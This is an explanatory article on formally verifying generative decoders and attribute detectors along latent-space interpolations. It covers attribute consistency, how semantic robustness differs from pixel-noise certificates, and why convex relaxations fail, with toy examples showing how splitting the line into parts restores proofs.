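# Certifying Generative Decoders Along Latent-Space Interpolations

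## What does it mean to certify a decoder along a line in its latent space?

A generative decoder is a neural network that turns a latent vector, a short list of numbers, into an image. Nearby latent vectors usually give similar images, so the straight line between two vectors gives a continuous series of images, such as a face that slowly turns or gains a moustache. Certifying the decoder along that line means proving a property of every image in the series, or of a stated share of them. The property usually concerns a second network, an attribute detector, which outputs one score per attribute ("bald", "young", "eyeglasses"), with a positive score meaning that it detects the attribute. The proof then shows that the network still detects the attribute while other things in the image change.

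Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, presented what they describe as the first proofs of this kind, using a verifier named ApproxLine. In the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*, Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) call the verifier GenProve. Earlier verifiers had mostly dealt with pixel noise too faint to notice. A turning head is a semantic change (a change in what the image shows) and is very hard to express as a formula on pixels.

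### A photograph, its mirror image and the line between them

Suppose a photograph shows a face turned slightly to the left. Flipping it horizontally gives the same face turned to the right. An encoder, the decoder's counterpart, compresses each picture into a latent vector: e1 for the photograph and e2 for its mirror image. Decoding e1 gives back an approximation of the photograph, which White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, calls a reconstruction. Decoding a point between e1 and e2 gives a picture that nobody took. With a good decoder it shows the same head at an intermediate angle. This procedure is interpolation, and the points it passes through form the latent segment:

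e1 + a(e2 − e1), with a from 0 to 1.

At a = 0 the decoder reconstructs the photograph, at a = 1 it reconstructs the mirror image, and somewhere near the middle the face should look into the camera. The decoder learns this rotation in training, so a particular line may not show it and has to be checked separately.

Mirman and colleagues ran this example on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. Their images had 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values, while their latent vectors had only 32 or 64 entries. None of the 40 attributes describes pose, so a good detector applied to a good decoder should return the same 40 answers at every point on the line.

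The second endpoint can be made by adding an attribute vector to the first, so no second photograph is needed. White describes this vector as the mean latent vector of images that have some attribute, such as a smile, minus the mean of those that lack it. Adding the smile vector to the encoding of an unsmiling face should make the decoded face smile. Mirman and colleagues computed a moustache vector m from 80,000 training images and analysed the line from e1 to e1 + 2m. Some decoders have no encoder. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), where the decoder is called the generator, latent vectors are drawn at random, and a line can join any two of them.

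### What a verifier has to prove

The networks in this example alternate two kinds of layer. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A ReLU layer applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each entry, which replaces negative entries with zero. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which the input (0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.5, −0.1) after the first affine layer, (0.5, 0) after the ReLU and (1, 0) after the last affine layer.

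As long as no ReLU's input changes sign, each ReLU stays on or off and the whole network acts as one affine function. A latent segment therefore breaks up into linear pieces, with a possible kink wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. The decoder that Mirman and colleagues used on CelebA had 74,128 neurons and the detector 24,676, so there can be many kinks. State-of-the-art generators typically end in a smooth function such as the sigmoid, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), while most of the verification literature assumes piecewise linear networks.

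The property itself is short. Let X be the latent segment, f the decoder, and Y the set of all images in which the detector finds the attribute. The verifier has to prove

f[X] ⊆ Y,

where f[X] stands for the set of all images f(x) with x in X. Every image on the line must lie in Y. Singh and colleagues write specifications for neural networks in general in this form, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, so a latent segment is one choice of precondition among many.

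Since the single number a fixes the position on the line, the same property has a one-dimensional version. Write n_D for the decoder, n_A for the detector and s_i(a) for the score of attribute i at position a:

s_i(a) = n_A(n_D(e1 + a(e2 − e1)))_i.

The property holds if s_i(a) > 0 for every a from 0 to 1. Plotting this score at 1,001 evenly spaced positions would approximate it reasonably well, but could miss a dip below zero narrower than 0.001. A finer grid would leave smaller gaps, but there would still be gaps. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, give this as the reason for formal verification in latent space, since the space is continuous and no amount of testing covers all the variations in it.

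A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (a point on the line where the property fails), or "unknown". It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true one. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that certified everything would be complete, but neither would be useful. Singh and colleagues note that verifying robustness is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so complete methods can take impractically long on large networks. Many verifiers are therefore designed to be faster but incomplete. Soundness is much harder to give up, because a certificate from an unsound verifier doesn't guarantee that the property holds.

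The scoring rules of the field's annual competition reflect this order of priorities. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a correct result earned 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, and an incorrect result incurred a 150-point penalty.

Properties of the form f[X] ⊆ Y compose, so they can be used to reason about the decoder f and the detector g together. Let Z be the set of score vectors in which the entry for the attribute is positive. If f[X] ⊆ Y and g[Y] ⊆ Z, then applying both networks to any point of X gives a point in Z. Y can be any set of images that includes everything the decoder produces on the line, provided the detector gives the attribute a positive score on every image in the set. If Y also includes other images on which the detector fails, the proof fails even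 though the property may be true. Mirman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each layer inside the networks. They look for a chain of sets, each containing everything the previous layer can output, and check whether the last set lies within Z.

Equivalently, one can join the two networks into one. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images of 8 × 16 pixels. The controller alone has 128 inputs, and it is hard to specify which input values look like a runway. With a generator in front, the joint network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables. Katz and colleagues then proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for all images that the generator can produce.

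This technique has since become routine. One benchmark in the 2025 competition joins a generator of road scenes to a discriminator that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a small latent region. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies an encoder, a decoder and a task network together, in a system that saves bandwidth by transmitting only task-relevant features. It reports formal guarantees for 44% of 600 properties.

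Even with the networks joined, the claim covers only generated images, not real photographs. In the face example, the detector receives only a reconstruction of the original picture, and Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that reconstructions may be less sharp and less varied than the images in the dataset.

### Every image, or a share of them

The property so far is deterministic, meaning that every point on the segment has to pass. For one face and its mirror image, Mirman and colleagues proved that in the worst case 32 of the 40 attributes held along the entire segment. For the others, a plain "no" is not very informative, because an attribute fails whether it vanishes for a thousandth of the segment or for half of it.

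A probabilistic property instead concerns how much of the line passes. It bounds the probability that the detector finds the attribute when a point is drawn uniformly from the segment and decoded. For example, it might state that this probability lies between 0.95 and 1, meaning that at least 95% of the line passes. Although the property is called probabilistic, GenProve's answer is certain, because it proves lower and upper limits, l and u, on the share that passes, with no sampling error. Testing random points gives a statistical guarantee, which holds only with a stated confidence, 99.99% in the sampling runs that Mirman and colleagues used for comparison.

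For shares, soundness means that the true share must lie between l and u. The interval from 0 to 1 always satisfies this but gives no information, so a useful verifier must also make the interval narrow. Mirman and colleagues recorded the interval from 0 to 1 whenever a method ran out of memory or exceeded 60 seconds.

Probabilistic guarantees, however, cannot be combined by multiplying their percentages. Suppose one proof shows that 95% of the line decodes into some set Y of images, and another shows that the detector finds the attribute on 95% of Y. Multiplying gives about 90%, but the true share of the line that passes could be zero. The detector's percentage depends on how one weights the images in Y, and the decoder may place all of its images in the 5% where the detector fails. Deterministic properties avoid the problem because they cover every image in Y.

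Mirman and colleagues restore composition by changing what the sets contain. X becomes a set with a single member, the uniform distribution on the segment. They replace the decoder with its pushforward, the map that takes a distribution over latent vectors to the resulting distribution over images. Decoding a uniformly random point on the segment gives a sample from the resulting image distribution. Y becomes the set of all image distributions in which the attribute has a probability between l and u. The claim is still that a map sends X into Y, and it splits into layers as before. However, the verifier must now track how probability is distributed over the images as well as where the images are.

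### Attribute consistency

The measure that Mirman and colleagues compute in this way is attribute consistency, the share of a latent segment on which the detector gives the same answer as at the start. For attribute i it is

C_i(e1, e2) = Pr[ sign n_A(n_D(e))_i = t ], with e drawn uniformly from the segment,

where t = sign n_A(n_D(e1))_i is the detector's answer at the first decoded image. Suppose the detector finds "young" for a in [0, 0.6] and again in [0.7, 1], but not in between. The consistency is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The deterministic property fails, the claim "at least 85% of the line" is true, and "at least 95%" is false. A verifier that returned the limits 0.89 and 0.91 would have settled all three questions.

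Consistency also applies to absent attributes. If the first decoded face is not bald, its consistency for "bald" is the share of the line on which the decoded face stays that way. The order of the endpoints can matter. If the detector finds an attribute only on the first 30% of the line, the consistency is 0.3 from that end and 0.7 from the other. In their speed comparisons, Mirman and colleagues average over attributes and over pairs of photographs, so a high mean can include an attribute whose consistency is near zero. With 40 attributes, the mean is about 0.975 if one attribute flips immediately after the start and the other 39 never change.

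More importantly, t is the detector's own output and the formula uses no human label, so a detector that answers "bald" for every face on the line has a consistency of 1 for "bald", however much hair the faces have. Singh and colleagues note more generally that a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust but very inaccurate. The decoder can also inflate consistency. If it leaves a person's glasses out of the first reconstruction and never restores them, the detector can correctly report "no glasses" all along the line, and consistency will be 1 even though the photograph shows glasses. If a decoder gave the same image for every latent vector, every attribute would be perfectly consistent.

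Comparing the answers with the photograph's label would expose some of these cases. Mirman and colleagues seem to do this in places, since their notation for the moustache experiment includes the label as a third argument, which is absent from the definition of consistency. A low score is evidence against the decoder if one trusts the detector, and against the detector if one trusts the decoder. If one trusts neither, it shows only that the two disagree somewhere along the line.

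"Uniform" refers to distance in latent space, so each tenth of the line counts for a tenth of the score, however common or rare its images are. White gives an example of how much this weighting can differ from how often the model draws the vectors. In a latent space with 100 dimensions and a standard Gaussian prior (the distribution from which the model draws its latent vectors), nearly all random vectors have a length close to 10. The midpoint between two of them averages their entries, which halves the variance, so its length is about √50, or 7. That is more than four standard deviations from the expected length, so the model would almost never draw such a vector, yet the middle of the line counts as much toward the consistency score as the ends. The dip in length may well be shallower between the encodings of a face and its mirror image, since they probably have much in common.

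Latent distance also doesn't measure how much the picture changes. Mirman and colleagues use a toy example with "images" of only two pixels, where the decoded line is a chain of straight stretches. One stretch is 0.5 long and another about 2.2, yet each comes from a fifth of the latent segment. Similarly, a decoded head could face the camera for half of the line and do most of its turning near the two ends. We could then infer little from a consistency of 0.9 about what share of the angles passed.

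## Why are guarantees against pixel noise not enough?

Most robustness certificates for image classifiers cover a norm ball, the set of all images within a fixed distance of one photograph. The distance is often the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the ball of radius ε around a photograph x is

B(x, ε) = {x′ : |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every colour value i}.

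The certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every image in the ball. The colour values can change in any combination, provided that none changes by more than ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as a maximum budget for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. With a small ε, the ball contains the photograph under every pattern of faint noise, but not the same person wearing glasses, because glasses change some pixels by more than ε.

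### How far glasses and a turned head move the pixels

*STYLEAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a radius of 24/255, or about 0.094, to train face-recognition models against pixel noise. Suppose a pixel on someone's cheek has a brightness of 0.75. If the person puts on glasses and a black frame with brightness 0.10 covers that pixel, its value changes by 0.65, about seven times the radius. If the head turns instead and dark hair with brightness 0.15 covers the pixel, the change is 0.60, more than six times the radius. One such pixel puts the whole image outside the ball, and both changes affect many pixels.

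*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) points out that small rotations and translations can produce an image that is far from the original in every p-norm (the family that includes L∞ and Euclidean distance), even though it looks almost the same to a person.

*Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) grants that a large enough ball covers every image that looks like the original, but a ball large enough to include the glasses is too large to certify a baldness detector for both a bald face and a face with hair. Its radius would have to be at least 0.65. At a radius of 0.5, the ball around any photograph already contains a uniform grey image with every value at 0.5, since no value between 0 and 1 is further from it than that. A detector certified at this radius for both faces would have to call the grey image both bald and not bald, which is impossible however well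 it works on real faces.

A larger ball adds other unwanted images besides the grey one. In the CelebA example, the ball lets 12,288 colour values vary independently, while one number, the angle, describes a head turn. Nearly all the added images are ones no camera would take, and the proof can fail on any of them.

### Do models that resist noise also resist visible changes?

A certificate for faint noise may be weak evidence of resistance to other changes. In one experiment, training against noise gave little protection against small shifts of the image. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on handwritten digits in several ways, then attacked each test digit with 100 random shifts of up to two pixels in each direction. With standard training, the attack succeeded on 52.0% of digits. Training against adversarial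 L∞ noise lowered this only to 45.5%, and a training method designed to make L∞ robustness provable left it at 51.0%. Adding shifted digits to the training data lowered it to 4.0%.

Shapira and colleagues tested seven face-recognition models against larger, semantic changes. Their attack, BoundStyle, encodes a photograph as a latent vector of StyleGAN3, a GAN that generates faces. It then searches for a nearby latent vector whose decoded face the model no longer matches to another photograph of the same person. A budget β limits how far the latent vector can move. The main directions it found correspond to changes such as ageing, pose and lighting. Shapira and colleagues used 372 pairs of photographs from two datasets, LFW and VGG-Face, and also asked 181 people to judge a sample of pairs.

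| Budget β | Models on LFW, correct | Models on VGG-Face, correct | People, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1–99.5% | 97.4–100% | about 85% |
| 1 | 90.3–94.9% | 75.6–85.3% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 83.3–88.9% | 67.3–80.8% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 69.4–78.7% | 52.6–65.4% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 39.5–52.6% | 32.0–45.5% | 33.2% |

Accuracy falls steeply for both the models and people. At β = 3, most participants no longer recognised the person, so a model may reject the match because the face really does look like someone else's. The rows for smaller edits are better evidence of a weakness in the models, although the models still did better than the participants on those edits. That comparison is rough because the participants saw a random mixture from both datasets.

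Shapira and colleagues trained a model on BoundStyle's semantic edits, with and without additional training against L∞ noise of up to 24/255. The additional training raised or lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by about one percentage point at most. It helped by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate, an attack that seems to mix semantic edits with imperceptible noise. Training on the semantic edits themselves did more against BoundStyle, raising one ResNet's accuracy from 70.8% to 84.3% at β = 2 on LFW. These gains are empirical, and Shapira and colleagues offer no certificate for them.

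A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then derives the class from them, which might help it cope better. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such a model with a standard classifier built on the same ResNet-50 backbone. Besides statistical certificates based on randomized smoothing, it reports an empirical test on generated images of 200 bird species. The test changed the images either by adding noise of length up to ε to the latent vector or by flipping some of 15 concepts inside the generator. The paper calls the latent noise "geometric", but the term does not refer to rotating the picture.

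Zhang and colleagues drew five random subsets of 200 images on which the two models initially agreed, and counted how often each model changed its answer. With latent noise of ε = 0.05, the standard classifier changed its answer on 27.1% of images and the bottleneck model on 31.4%. The rates were 42.7% and 45.0% after flipping one concept, and 77.7% and 80.1% after flipping five. The bottleneck model was less stable at every setting, but only the gap at five concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

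In the same test on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten well-separated classes, flipping five concepts changed only about 0.7% of answers for either model, and flipping ten changed about 6%. Part of the difference may come from the test, which compares each model's answer with its own earlier one. A bird with five altered features could well belong to another species, so a changed answer could be correct. The high rates of changed answers on birds therefore don't measure how many mistakes the models made, but they do show that stability under semantic changes depends heavily on the task, so one has to check it for the particular change and classifier.

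### Rotation has a formula, but ageing doesn't

For some visible changes, such as rotating a flat picture, we can describe the set of changed images directly. To find a pixel's value after a rotation by angle φ, we rotate its position back into the original picture. That position usually lands between four original pixels, and the new value is a weighted average of theirs, so the pixel's value is an explicit function p(φ).

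DeepG, the verifier that Balunović and colleagues built in 2019, encloses this function between two straight lines:

w_l φ + b_l ≤ p(φ) ≤ w_u φ + b_u, for every φ in the chosen range.

Earlier work used interval arithmetic to pass a range of angles through each operation in the formula, losing some precision at every step. DeepG instead fits the lines to the whole formula as a single function. It first fits them by sampling, which alone would be unsound, and then corrects the result.

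Balunović and colleagues illustrate this with one pixel of a handwritten digit and angles from 0 to π/4 (about 0.785 radians). They sample the pixel at angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and get the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. A linear program finds the line that stays at or below all five points with the smallest average gap, which is 1.07 − 0.9φ. This line touches the first and last samples, but it may rise above the true curve at unsampled angles.

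DeepG next bounds the largest violation, the maximum of 1.07 − 0.9φ − p(φ) over the whole range. It uses an upper bound on how fast this difference can change with the angle. Within a small interval of angles, the difference can't exceed its value at the midpoint plus this bound times half the interval's width. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest resulting maximum until the result is accurate to a chosen tolerance. In the example, it finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by both amounts gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which lies below the curve at every angle. The same procedure gives an upper line.

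Once two lines bound each pixel's value, an ordinary verifier can try to prove that the classifier answers correctly on every image within those bounds. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG, the method of Balunović and colleagues, certified 87.8% of the images that the network classified correctly, while interval bounds certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 77.0% and interval bounds certified none.

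Later work has mainly made the method faster. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) introduced Super-DeepG, which replaces the linear program with a direct formula and the repeated splitting with a fixed grid, so that a graphics processor can handle all pixels in parallel. Super-DeepG certified 98% of digits under rotations of up to 30 degrees, the same as DeepG, but took 0.40 seconds per image instead of 210.72. Some of that speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images under rotations of up to 5 degrees, for a network with no special geometric training.

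Both versions need p(φ), because sampling requires the pixel's exact value at a given angle and the correction requires a bound on its slope. Colour and lighting changes also have formulas, which *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against a Family of Semantic Perturbations* adds to the classifier as extra input layers. But nobody has a formula that computes each pixel of an older face from a photograph and a number of years, or one that adds a smile. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) counts even fake eyeglasses among the attacks that are difficult to specify mathematically. DeepG's rotation also can't represent a head turning in three dimensions, because the turn can reveal an ear that the original photograph doesn't show.

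A decoder supplies the missing function, giving every pixel as an explicit function of the position a on the latent segment, though this function is long and its weights come from training. GCERT, the method in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023), likewise passes a latent segment through a generator into the classifier under test. Unlike a rotation formula, which is correct by definition, a decoder may draw "older" badly or change something else along with it.

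### What a proof can test, and what a failed proof means

The decoder can be wrong, so Mirman and colleagues describe three uses for their verifier: testing a classifier with a trusted generator, testing a generator with a trusted classifier, and testing whether the two agree when we trust neither.

In all three, a failed proof may simply mean that the verifier was too imprecise. But if the upper limit on the share of the line that passes is below 1, some of the line must really fail. Mirman and colleagues found such a case when they added a moustache to a face. They proved that 30 of the 40 attributes held along the entire line, but "no beard" held on only 83.522% to 83.528% of it, so about a sixth of the line fails. The original face probably had no beard.

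If we trust the generator, the faces on the failing part of the line have a moustache but still no beard, and the detector wrongly classifies the moustache as a beard. We could decode some points from that part of the line and add the images to the detector's training data.

If we trust the detector, we can conclude from the same numbers that the generator has drawn a beard as well as a moustache. This is plausible because the moustache vector is an average over many faces, and many men with a moustache also have a beard. We can also use a trusted detector to rank generators. Mirman and colleagues used one detector to compare four autoencoders (pairs of an encoder and a decoder) on the same turning head, and obtained bounds less than 3 × 10⁻⁶ wide.

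If we trust neither network, someone has to look at the decoded faces to find out which network to repair. A successful proof is also weaker in this case, because both networks learned from CelebA and may make the same mistake all along the line.

The property itself may also be wrong, whichever network we trust. If the people who labelled CelebA counted a moustache as a kind of beard, then the "no beard" attribute should change somewhere along this line, and a generator and detector that had both learned the labels perfectly would still fail the test.

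## Why do convex over-approximations fail on decoded images?

Most verifiers replace the exact set of values that each layer can output with a larger set that is easier to compute with. The larger set is usually convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the replacement is then called a convex relaxation. Relaxation keeps the verifier sound, but on a latent segment it can add images that the decoder never produces. If the detector fails on any of these images, the verifier can't complete the proof.

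### Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds

The simplest convex set is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through a small network with inputs x1 in [−2, 2] and x2 in [−1, 3]. The first layer computes 2x1 + x2, which lies in [−5, 7], and −3x1 + 4x2, which lies in [−10, 18]. Applying ReLU to these gives h1 in [0, 7] and h2 in [0, 18]. The next layer computes k1 = ReLU(4h1 − 2h2), with bounds [0, 28], and k2 = ReLU(2h1 + h2), with bounds [0, 32]. For the output, k2 − 2k1, interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32], while the exact range is [−33, 18.89].

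An output of −56 would require both k1 = 28 and k2 = 0. But k1 reaches 28 only when h1 = 7 and h2 = 0, and then k2 is 14. A box can't represent this dependence between neurons, so the error tends to grow from layer to layer.

A zonotope can express some of it. It describes each neuron as a central value plus multiples of noise terms, which range from −1 to 1 and which the neurons share. A latent segment is itself a zonotope with a single noise term t:

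(e1 + e2)/2 + t(e2 − e1)/2, with t from −1 to 1.

Affine layers turn one zonotope into another without loss, and so does a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout. The loss comes from unstable neurons, whose input can be positive or negative. If the input z of such a neuron ranges from −1 to 1, then ReLU(z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The zonotope includes this whole band and needs a new noise term to represent its height.

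Linear bound propagation, the method behind the verifiers CROWN and DeepPoly, also encloses each unstable neuron between two lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for some α between 0 and 1. The verifier then substitutes these lines into one another, from the network's output back to its input. This gives two linear functions that bound the detector's score from below and above. If the lower one is positive on the whole input set, so is the score.

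### The average of two decoded faces

In the turning-head example, a convex set that contains both endpoint images also contains their pixel-wise average. This average looks like a double exposure, with two half-transparent faces on top of each other, whereas the decoder should produce a single face at the midpoint of the latent segment. If the detector rejects the double exposure, the proof fails, even though no point on the segment decodes to that image. Mirman and colleagues made this argument in 2020.

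In the 2021 version, Mirman and colleagues write that the images come from a highly non-convex set, which rules out most existing verifiers. Non-convexity alone isn't enough to cause a failure, though. A more exact condition follows from a lemma by Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. Let X be the latent segment, f the decoder and g the detector's score for one attribute. The convex hull conv(f[X]) is the smallest convex set containing all the decoded images, and it consists of all their weighted averages. For any verifier that relaxes the joint network layer by layer,

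proved lower bound on the score ≤ minimum of g over conv(f[X]).

Such a verifier therefore can't prove that the attribute holds along the whole line if the detector gives any weighted average of decoded images a score of zero or less. The average of the two endpoints is the easiest to compute. The inequality also holds if we divide the joint network at another layer, so a hull of hidden activations inside the decoder can also prevent the proof.

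Replacing the decoded images with their convex hull loses precision because the hull then passes through nonlinear layers, whose outputs on the added images may be very different from their outputs on the decoded ones. If everything after the decoder were affine, no precision would be lost, because an affine function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull. Taking a hull only at the final output would also be harmless, because the scores that count as a detection form a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), and a half-space that contains a set also contains its hull.

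Mao and colleagues prove that considering more neurons together doesn't remove the problem in general. For any convex input polytope, including any latent segment, and any error size, there is a ReLU network on which even the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation is off by at least that much. Treating several consecutive layers as one block is exact if the block is the whole network, but for any fixed smaller fraction of the layers there are again networks with arbitrarily large errors. They construct these networks by inserting enough layers that just copy their input that no block can include layers from both before and after the copies. These are existence results, so a particular decoder and detector may not cause trouble. For example, a detector might well accept a double exposure of two bald heads as bald.

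### A decoder with two pixels

A very small example shows the failure in numbers. Suppose a decoder produces images of two pixels from the position a on the latent segment:

d(a) = (a, |2a − 1|), with a from 0 to 1.

The decoded images form a V. It starts at (0, 1), goes down to (0.5, 0) and comes back up to (1, 1). Let the detector's score be

0.5 − x2 + |2x1 − 1|,

where x1 and x2 are now the two pixels. Both functions are small ReLU networks, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

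On a decoded image, x1 = a and x2 = |2a − 1|, so the two absolute values cancel and the score is 0.5 everywhere on the line. The average of the two endpoint images is (0.5, 1), and its score is 0.5 − 1 + 0 = −0.5. The detector therefore rejects the average, even though it accepts every image the decoder can produce. Any convex relaxation of the whole line must include this average, so no layer-by-layer convex relaxation of the whole line can prove the property.

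The convex hull of the V is the most precise convex set that contains it, but here it gives the same lowest score as a box, the crudest. The hull is the triangle with corners at (0, 1), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), and its lowest score is −0.5, at the average. The box is the full square from 0 to 1 in both pixels, and its lowest score is also −0.5. A zonotope gives −0.5 as well, because the bands around ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have opposite slopes that cancel when we add them, leaving only the bound that x2 lies between 0 and 1.

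This failure requires a nonlinear detector. With the affine score 2 − x2, the lowest value would be 1 on the V, the triangle and the square. We can make the error as large as we like by multiplying the original score by a constant. With a factor of 100, the true score is 50 everywhere and the best bound is −50.

### What the convex verifiers proved in 2020

A real detector might accept the averaged faces, so experiments are also needed. Mirman and colleagues took 100 pairs of CelebA photographs with matching attribute labels and tried to bound the average attribute consistency between them. They could prove nothing with the fastest method, which used hybrid zonotopes to save memory by storing part of the uncertainty as a box. ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds, and its lower and upper bounds were on average less than 0.002 apart.

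More precise zonotope methods needed too much GPU memory for these networks, so Mirman and colleagues adapted the networks to MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, where the attribute is the digit shown. They ran two such methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, on 100 pairs of digits. Neither method proved anything, and neither ran out of time, so they failed because they were too imprecise. An exact method settled all the cases but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. The main text gives the MNIST decoder 74,128 neurons, the same as the CelebA decoder, but the appendix gives it 14,512, so the size of the network tested is unclear.

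These results fit the convex-hull argument but don't establish that the hull caused the failures. A zonotope that has passed through thousands of unstable neurons contains far more than the hull of the decoded images, and this looseness might have been enough to block every proof. Mirman and colleagues don't report how the detector scored the averaged images, which would take only one run of the detector per pair to check. If the score has the wrong sign, no layer-by-layer relaxation of the whole line can succeed; otherwise, a tighter relaxation might still work.

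### Can convex bounds prove a share of the line?

A verifier that can't prove the property for every image might still prove it for a share of them. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives such shares from linear bounds. If a linear function L lies below the score everywhere, the score is positive wherever L is, so the probability that the score is positive is at least the probability that L is.

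PROVEN was designed for random pixel noise, where it can help a lot. On a small digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, the certified radius was 0.02746 when every noise pattern had to pass and 0.04912 when only 99.99% of them, by probability, had to. On a seven-layer network for colour images, the gain was only 10.6%. Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence, but they compute it from the bounds without drawing samples, so it is closer to a guaranteed bound on the share of noise patterns that pass than to a statistical guarantee.

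The averaged image also causes a problem on a latent segment. The images that the relaxation allows at a = 0.5 include the average of the two endpoint images, so L(0.5) can't be higher than the detector's score for that average. In the two-pixel example, L(0.5) ≤ −0.5. For bounded noise, PROVEN computes the probability with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms can stray from its mean. The resulting formula returns 0 whenever L is negative at the centre of the input range. PROVEN would therefore report that at least 0% of the line passes, although all of it does.

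Mirman and colleagues also concluded that PROVEN should return 0, but they argued it on paper and report no run of PROVEN. Their argument is that L would be zero or negative everywhere, which is slightly too strong. In the two-pixel example, linear bound propagation can also produce the tilted line

L(a) = 2a − 1.5,

by choosing α = 1 for one of the detector's two ReLUs and α = 0 for the other. This line is positive for a > 0.75. The general theorem behind PROVEN uses the exact distribution of L instead of Hoeffding's inequality, and would give a lower limit of 25%.

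No other line does better, since L can be at most −0.5 in the middle and at most 0.5 at either end. More generally, a straight line that is negative at the midpoint is positive on less than half of the segment. So if the detector rejects the average of the endpoints, a single linear bound over the whole segment certifies less than half of it.

### Cutting the line into parts

All of these failures come from putting the whole line into one convex set. An alternative is to split the line into parts, relax each part separately and check that every part passes. The two endpoint images are then in different sets, so their average need not be in any of them.

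In the two-pixel example, this works with very few parts. The true score is always 0.5, and the table gives the lowest score each method can guarantee across all parts when we cut the line into equal lengths. For the boxes, interval arithmetic treats the absolute value as a single operation.

| Equal parts | Boxes | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
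| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With four parts, for instance, a ranges from 0 to 0.25 in the first part, so |2a − 1| ranges from 0.5 to 1. Interval arithmetic combines the highest x2 with the lowest value of |2x1 − 1| and gets a lower bound of 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0. This isn't enough, because a detection requires a positive score. Five parts raise the bound to 0.1, which proves the property. For any even number n of parts, the bound is 0.5 − 2/n, which approaches the true score as n grows.

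Zonotopes need only two parts, because the cut at a = 0.5 falls exactly on the tip of the V. No neuron changes sign within either part, so the relaxation loses no precision. With three parts, the tip lies inside the middle part, where the relaxation loses some precision, but the bound stays positive. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that their most precise layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact if every part stays a convex polytope through all the layers.

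Cutting the line into segments and bounding each with its own box also gives a lower bound on the share of the line that passes. With three boxes, the middle third has a guaranteed score of at least 0.17, while the outer thirds can't be certified. At least a third of the line therefore passes, compared with the 25% guaranteed by the best single linear bound.

In principle, the method also works beyond toy examples. An affine layer with weight matrix W turns a box with half-widths r into one with half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and a ReLU never makes an interval wider. Cutting the line into n equal parts therefore makes the upper bound on the width of the score's interval n times smaller. So if the true score stays above some positive minimum along the line, enough boxes will always prove that the score is positive.

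This reply is much stronger for a latent segment than for pixel noise. Halving a segment gives two parts, while halving the range of each of the 12,288 colour values in a norm ball gives 2 to the power of 12,288 parts. Verifiers for such high-dimensional sets usually choose what to split as they go, a strategy called branch-and-bound. Marzari and colleagues describe these verifiers as splitting either the input region or an unstable ReLU into its two cases, and stopping when they have proved every part or found a counterexample.

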